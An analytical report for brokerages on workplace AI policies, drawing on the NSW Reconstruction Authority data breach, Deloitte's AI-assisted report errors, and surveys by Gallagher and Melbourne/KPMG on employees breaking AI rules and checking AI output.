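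The closest public case in broking is an American lawsuit over client data. *Sequoia sues after departing broker allegedly used AI app* (Romero, 2026) reports Sequoia's allegations that a departing benefits broker captured clients' renewal information with an unapproved AI note-taking app and kept it after joining a direct competitor.

An app can be unapproved because the firm has banned it or because nobody has asked about it. A written ban might not stop someone who intended to take the notes, but would make it harder to argue later that the firm had tolerated the app. Departing brokers could always take a notebook, but a transcript of every renewal call contains far more.

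### The flood victims' spreadsheet

In March 2025 a contractor at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state agency, uploaded a spreadsheet about flood-affected homeowners to ChatGPT. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* page, the file had more than 12,000 rows and contained personal information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. It contained no bank details or tax file numbers. The authority found no evidence that the data had become public or that a third party had accessed it.

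A relevant rule already existed. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had breached state government IT policies by downloading the file. The contractor then uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account. The authority says it has since given staff clear guidance on unapproved AI platforms. An independent review also found a need for "stronger action-oriented policies", clearer decision-making and more regular reviews of security controls.

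An explicit AI rule might have prevented the upload if the contractor didn't know that ChatGPT was off limits, but it would probably have made little difference if they knew the IT policies and ignored them. The contractor's reasons are not public.

Some of the authority's later changes do not depend on staff reading a policy. It limited manual downloads from core systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. Either measure would probably have prevented the breach if it had applied to the system that held this file, because staff would be unlikely to retype 12,000 rows. A small brokerage could similarly restrict who can export client lists from its broking system.

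The authority discovered the upload through IT monitoring, which many small brokerages probably lack. It then had trouble establishing what the file contained, because the contractor did not at first hand over the right files and the ChatGPT account was personal. The responsible minister was not formally told until July, and the people affected were notified in October, about seven months after the upload. A brokerage could more easily meet the Privacy Act's 30-day limit for assessing a breach if staff used accounts it controlled and could search.

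### Deloitte's report to the government

The consultancy Deloitte had more specific AI rules, but its report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations still contained AI errors. The department had hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations, and Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. A welfare academic noticed numerous errors and told a journalist, whose enquiry appears in emails the department released.

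In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained how its team had used AI. The department had agreed that the team could use a ChatGPT-based tool, hosted on the department's own system, to analyse computer code. Before issuing the report, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's private AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The letter mentions no consent from the department for these later tasks.

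Deloitte said in the letter that the errors it traced to AI were in the citations, even though the team had given the AI the complete list of sources. Fortune (2025) reported that the corrected version also removed made-up quotes attributed to a federal court judge and references to nonexistent reports. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. It agreed to a partial refund, according to Lockton's *Emerging risk and insurance considerations from AI misuse and data exposure events*.

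An AI policy might exempt some tasks from checking because they seem harmless, such as formatting citations or, in a brokerage, reformatting an insurer's schedule. Deloitte's platform used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But one wrong digit in a flood excess could still cost a client thousands of dollars.

Deloitte's rules covered this risk. The firm said everyone on the team had received training in responsible AI use, including the importance of reviewing all output against source materials. The September letter said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. But in an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) said appropriate review and oversight processes "were not followed". Perhaps somebody reviewed the output, but less thoroughly than the rules required.

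The difference matters to a brokerage deciding what to change. If Deloitte's staff checked as instructed and still missed the errors, the firm needed a better method of checking. If they skipped part of the review, it needed a way to detect the omission. As a practical remedy, Deloitte could have required a named person to open every cited source and record having done so. Yarraby's clauses on checking and records have the same purpose.

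Lockton, a broker, attributes both Australian cases to poor governance and quality checks rather than to the use of AI itself. That is broadly fair, but no single rule would have prevented both. Even careful proofreading of ChatGPT's answers would not have protected the flood victims' data. Deloitte's private platform kept information confidential but did not prevent the wrong citations, so a brokerage that pays for a secure AI product still risks errors in what it produces.

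### What Gallagher's survey measured

Insurance News' *Policy wordings written for ‘pre-AI world’* reports that one in five insurance professionals surveyed by the brokerage Gallagher said a client had experienced a loss or claim due to AI-related risks in the past year. A client could suffer such a loss if, for example, its AI-controlled product injures someone or a criminal uses a cloned voice to trick its accounts department into making a payment. The client's broker may have had nothing to do with the loss, so the figure doesn't measure brokers' mistakes.

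The figure is also a share of professionals, not clients. If each professional looks after 200 clients and each client has a 1 in 900 chance of an AI-related loss in a year, about 20% of professionals will have at least one affected client (1 − (899/900)²⁰⁰). Several professionals might have had the same large client in mind. AI-related losses could therefore be rare even with a figure of one in five.

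Gallagher says the research company Opinium surveyed 1,250 business leaders in several countries in November and December 2025. It is unclear how many insurance professionals answered. Gallagher sells insurance and advice on risk, so it has an interest in drawing attention to AI losses.

Reports of the survey differ on how much insurers paid. Insurance News reports that just over half of the AI-related claims were fully covered, while Carrier Management (2026) reports that just over half were covered. If Insurance News is right, insurers may have paid part of many other claims.

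Insurance professionals in the survey also said where they expected AI losses to appear. In Gallagher's *Classes of business insurance professionals expect to see losses*, 33% chose cyber liability and 30% product liability. A category that combined professional indemnity insurance with directors' liability came fourth, at 21%. These are expectations, and they cover all insured professions, including accountants and engineers, not just brokers.

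Paige Cheasley, who leads Gallagher's technology practice in Canada, said that insurers might start to exclude AI risks from professional liability policies but that Gallagher had seen nothing specific yet. W. R. Berkley had already drafted an AI exclusion, so Cheasley may have been referring to the Canadian market.

### Employees who break the rules

The largest body of evidence on how staff behave is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Each country had about 1,000 respondents, who broadly matched the national population by age, gender and region. More than 32,000 of all respondents were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The University of Melbourne ran the study independently, with part of the funding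 from the consultancy KPMG.

Melbourne Business School's *The Australian Story* reports that 48% of Australian employees who use AI had used it in ways that broke company policies, including uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. Among the same group, 60% had hidden their use of AI, 57% had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes at work because of it. Only 30% of employees said their organisation had a policy on the use of generative AI.

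The Australian sample for these questions was fairly small. If two-thirds of the roughly 1,000 Australians surveyed had jobs, the same share as in the whole survey, and about six in ten of those used AI, then roughly 400 people answered, and the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a snapshot of the Australian results, puts the share who broke policies at 44%, not 48%. The higher figure probably combines several kinds of rule-breaking. The global report counts anyone who did something even "rarely", so these figures do not show how often they did it.

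Although only 30% said they had a company policy on generative AI, 48% broke company policies. This may be partly because the 48% covers only AI users. Some employees may also have broken general confidentiality rules, which apply to chatbots too, so staff can break a brokerage's rules by using AI even if it has no AI policy.

Across all 47 countries, 67% of employees whose organisations had banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, or done something similar. The figure was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective and that a policy does not guarantee compliance.

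The result for bans is weaker than it looks, because the percentages appear to cover only employees who use AI. A ban that works removes the obedient employees from the calculation, since they stop using AI altogether. The two firms in this table are invented, but their shares of AI users match the survey's:

| | Firm with a ban | Firm with no policy |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| Use AI at work | 15 | 60 |
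| Have uploaded company information | 10 | 20 |
| Uploaders as a share of AI users | 67% | 33% |
| Uploaders as a share of all employees | 10% | 20% |

In this example, the firm with the ban has half as many employees who upload information, but the survey's measure makes it look twice as bad. The real numbers could be very different, but the published percentages don't rule out a case like this one.

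That argument is a weaker explanation for the 56% at firms whose policies guide AI use. These firms would have fewer uploaders per employee than firms with no policy only if their share of employees using AI were less than 59% as high (33 ÷ 56). This is unlikely, because firms that rely heavily on AI have more reason to write a policy.

Heavier use may explain much of the gap, since people who use chatbots more often have more chances to upload the wrong file. Some firms may also have written their policies after an incident. Differences between countries could contribute, because employees in emerging economies reported both more AI use and more policies. The comparison does not appear to adjust for any of these factors, so it does not show that policies encourage uploads.

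Insurance staff seem no more careful with AI than other employees. After accounting for how often people used AI, the researchers found no difference between industries in careless or inappropriate use. The interviews ended in January 2025, nearly two years before NIBA released its research. Many employers have since introduced AI tools and rules, so the size of the problem may have changed considerably.

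### Training, approved tools and technical limits

Gillespie and colleagues recommend clear guidance and training, but their results on training are mixed. Of the employees with some AI training or education, 63% reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to regularly question AI output (53% against 40%). Training accounted for only about 3% of the variation in each of these measures.

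"Training" here could mean a university course or an online video about writing better prompts, and neither would necessarily teach an employee to keep a claims file out of ChatGPT. People who seek out AI training may also have been more adventurous with AI already. The result is a reason to doubt that just any AI course will make staff careful, but it doesn't show whether an hour spent on a brokerage's own rules and typical mistakes would.

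In a separate statistical model, employees' AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of AI and ability to use it, was the strongest predictor of whether they questioned AI output. Its coefficient was 0.41, compared with 0.11 for their organisation's AI governance, which included policies, monitoring and named responsibility. A higher coefficient means a stronger association when the other factors in the model stay the same. The model cannot isolate the effect of policies because they were only one part of the governance measure.

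Approved tools give staff an alternative to free chatbots, but many still use both. Across the 47 countries, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, or at least 29% of those who used an employer's tool. The overlap could be much higher, as it was in the Gartner research that Cake & Arrow cited.

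Neither study shows what those employees would have done without an approved tool. A broker who used to put 50 client files a year into a free chatbot might now put in two, and would still count as using both. The number of files and the information in them would measure the effect of an approved tool better than the number of people who use both.

Technical limits are easier to justify because they work even when an employee has forgotten the rule. APRA found that large financial firms underused them. But no comparison shows how many uploads they prevent, and at a firm like Yarraby they don't cover employees' own phones.

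### How much checking can catch

Most AI policies depend on a person checking the output, but Gillespie and colleagues found that only about half of employees who regularly used AI engaged critically with it, for example by checking the output's accuracy before using it. Two-thirds had at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it.

These figures show how often people say they check, but not how many errors they find. Surveys can't measure that well, because people don't know about the errors they missed. Researchers can measure it with a controlled experiment in which they plant known errors in AI output, give the output to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group to check it against the source, and count the errors each group misses.

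The number of serious errors that reach clients depends heavily on the share that checkers catch. If a brokerage uses AI for 1,000 policy comparisons a year and 5% contain a serious error, 50 comparisons will need correcting. If brokers catch 80% of these, 10 will reach clients, compared with 25 if they catch half.

A more accurate tool does not necessarily reduce the number of serious errors that reach clients. In the study's model, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to question its output, with a coefficient of −0.24. Suppose a better tool makes serious errors in only 2% of the 1,000 comparisons, but brokers come to trust it and catch only half of them. Ten errors would still reach clients, as before.

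A second checker helps only if they do more than repeat the first check. If two brokers each catch 80% of the original 50 errors independently, only two get through. But if both read the AI's table without opening the insurers' documents, they will probably miss the same errors. For instance, Elena's higher flood excess appeared only in the rival insurer's schedule.

Yarraby's training exercise, in which staff look for an error in an AI summary, gives the owner a rough idea of how well they check. But staff know that the summary contains an error, which makes it considerably easier to find than it would be on a busy afternoon in June. The group is also small, so if eight of the ten find the error, the true catch rate for similar staff could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A more realistic test would be to plant occasional errors in ordinary work, after telling staff that this may happen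 and with a safeguard to stop the errors reaching clients.

### Whether policies reduce incidents

The available evidence does not show that firms with AI policies have fewer incidents. In the closest comparison, the Melbourne study, people who worked under a policy were more likely to have uploaded information. But the study counted what individuals remembered doing, not leaks or client losses at each firm. By that measure, a brokerage where 20 people each uploaded a harmless brochure would look worse than one where a single employee uploaded 500 medical reports.

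The NSW and Deloitte cases also don't show that policies fail more often than they succeed, because cases where an employee follows the policy don't make the news. Large organisations usually have policies, so most of their publicised incidents will happen under one even if policies work well. For example, if 90% of large organisations have a policy and having one halves the rate of incidents, about 82% of incidents will still occur at organisations with a policy (0.45 ÷ 0.55).

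Comparing firms with and without written AI policies is not enough to show that the policies reduce incidents. Owners who write policies may be more careful in general, hire better staff and buy safer software, so their firms could have fewer incidents even if the policies had no effect.

A licensee with many authorised representatives could fairly test whether an AI policy reduces serious uploads by introducing it at a randomly chosen half of its businesses and at the rest six months later, while monitoring uploads in the same way at all of them. Even with 190 businesses, if the policy cut the share with a serious upload from 20% to 10%, the difference would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

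For now, the argument that policies prevent incidents is mostly about how they could work. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who used AI had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. A short, clear rule could change the behaviour of those willing to follow it. It would probably have less effect on someone like the overloaded account manager in Cake & Arrow's interviews, who preferred not to ask. A rule that named an approved tool capable of the same work would be more likely to influence both.

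### What a policy is worth afterwards

An AI policy can also help after something has gone wrong, mainly if it leads staff to keep records and report problems quickly. Insurance News describes a dispute, not involving AI, over a change a broker made to a business insurance policy in 2021. The complaints body AFCA found that the broker had breached a duty of care and failed to keep adequate records of the client's instructions and the advice given. A statement of the client's answers was unsigned, and no emails or phone calls supported it.

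AFCA found no financial loss, because the client could not have obtained other cover. But it said the missing records had made the dispute "unnecessarily protracted" and caused the client considerable stress. Records of an AI-assisted comparison could shorten a dispute, even if they show that the broker made a mistake. A policy requiring such records would not help a brokerage that failed to keep them.

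Eleven days after the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte could tell the government which AI tools its team had used, for which tasks and with what training. It still had to correct the report, apologise and refund part of its fee. Critics could also judge Deloitte by its own rules, and it acknowledged in its October letter that it had not met them.

Few firms seem to have planned for an AI incident in detail. Gallagher found that 39% of British business leaders had a response plan specific to AI. A ten-person brokerage could fit the essentials on one page: whom to tell, how to find out what an employee uploaded, and when to call the insurer. The NSW authority's seven-month delay suggests that finding out what was uploaded may be the hardest part, particularly when the account belongs to someone who has left.
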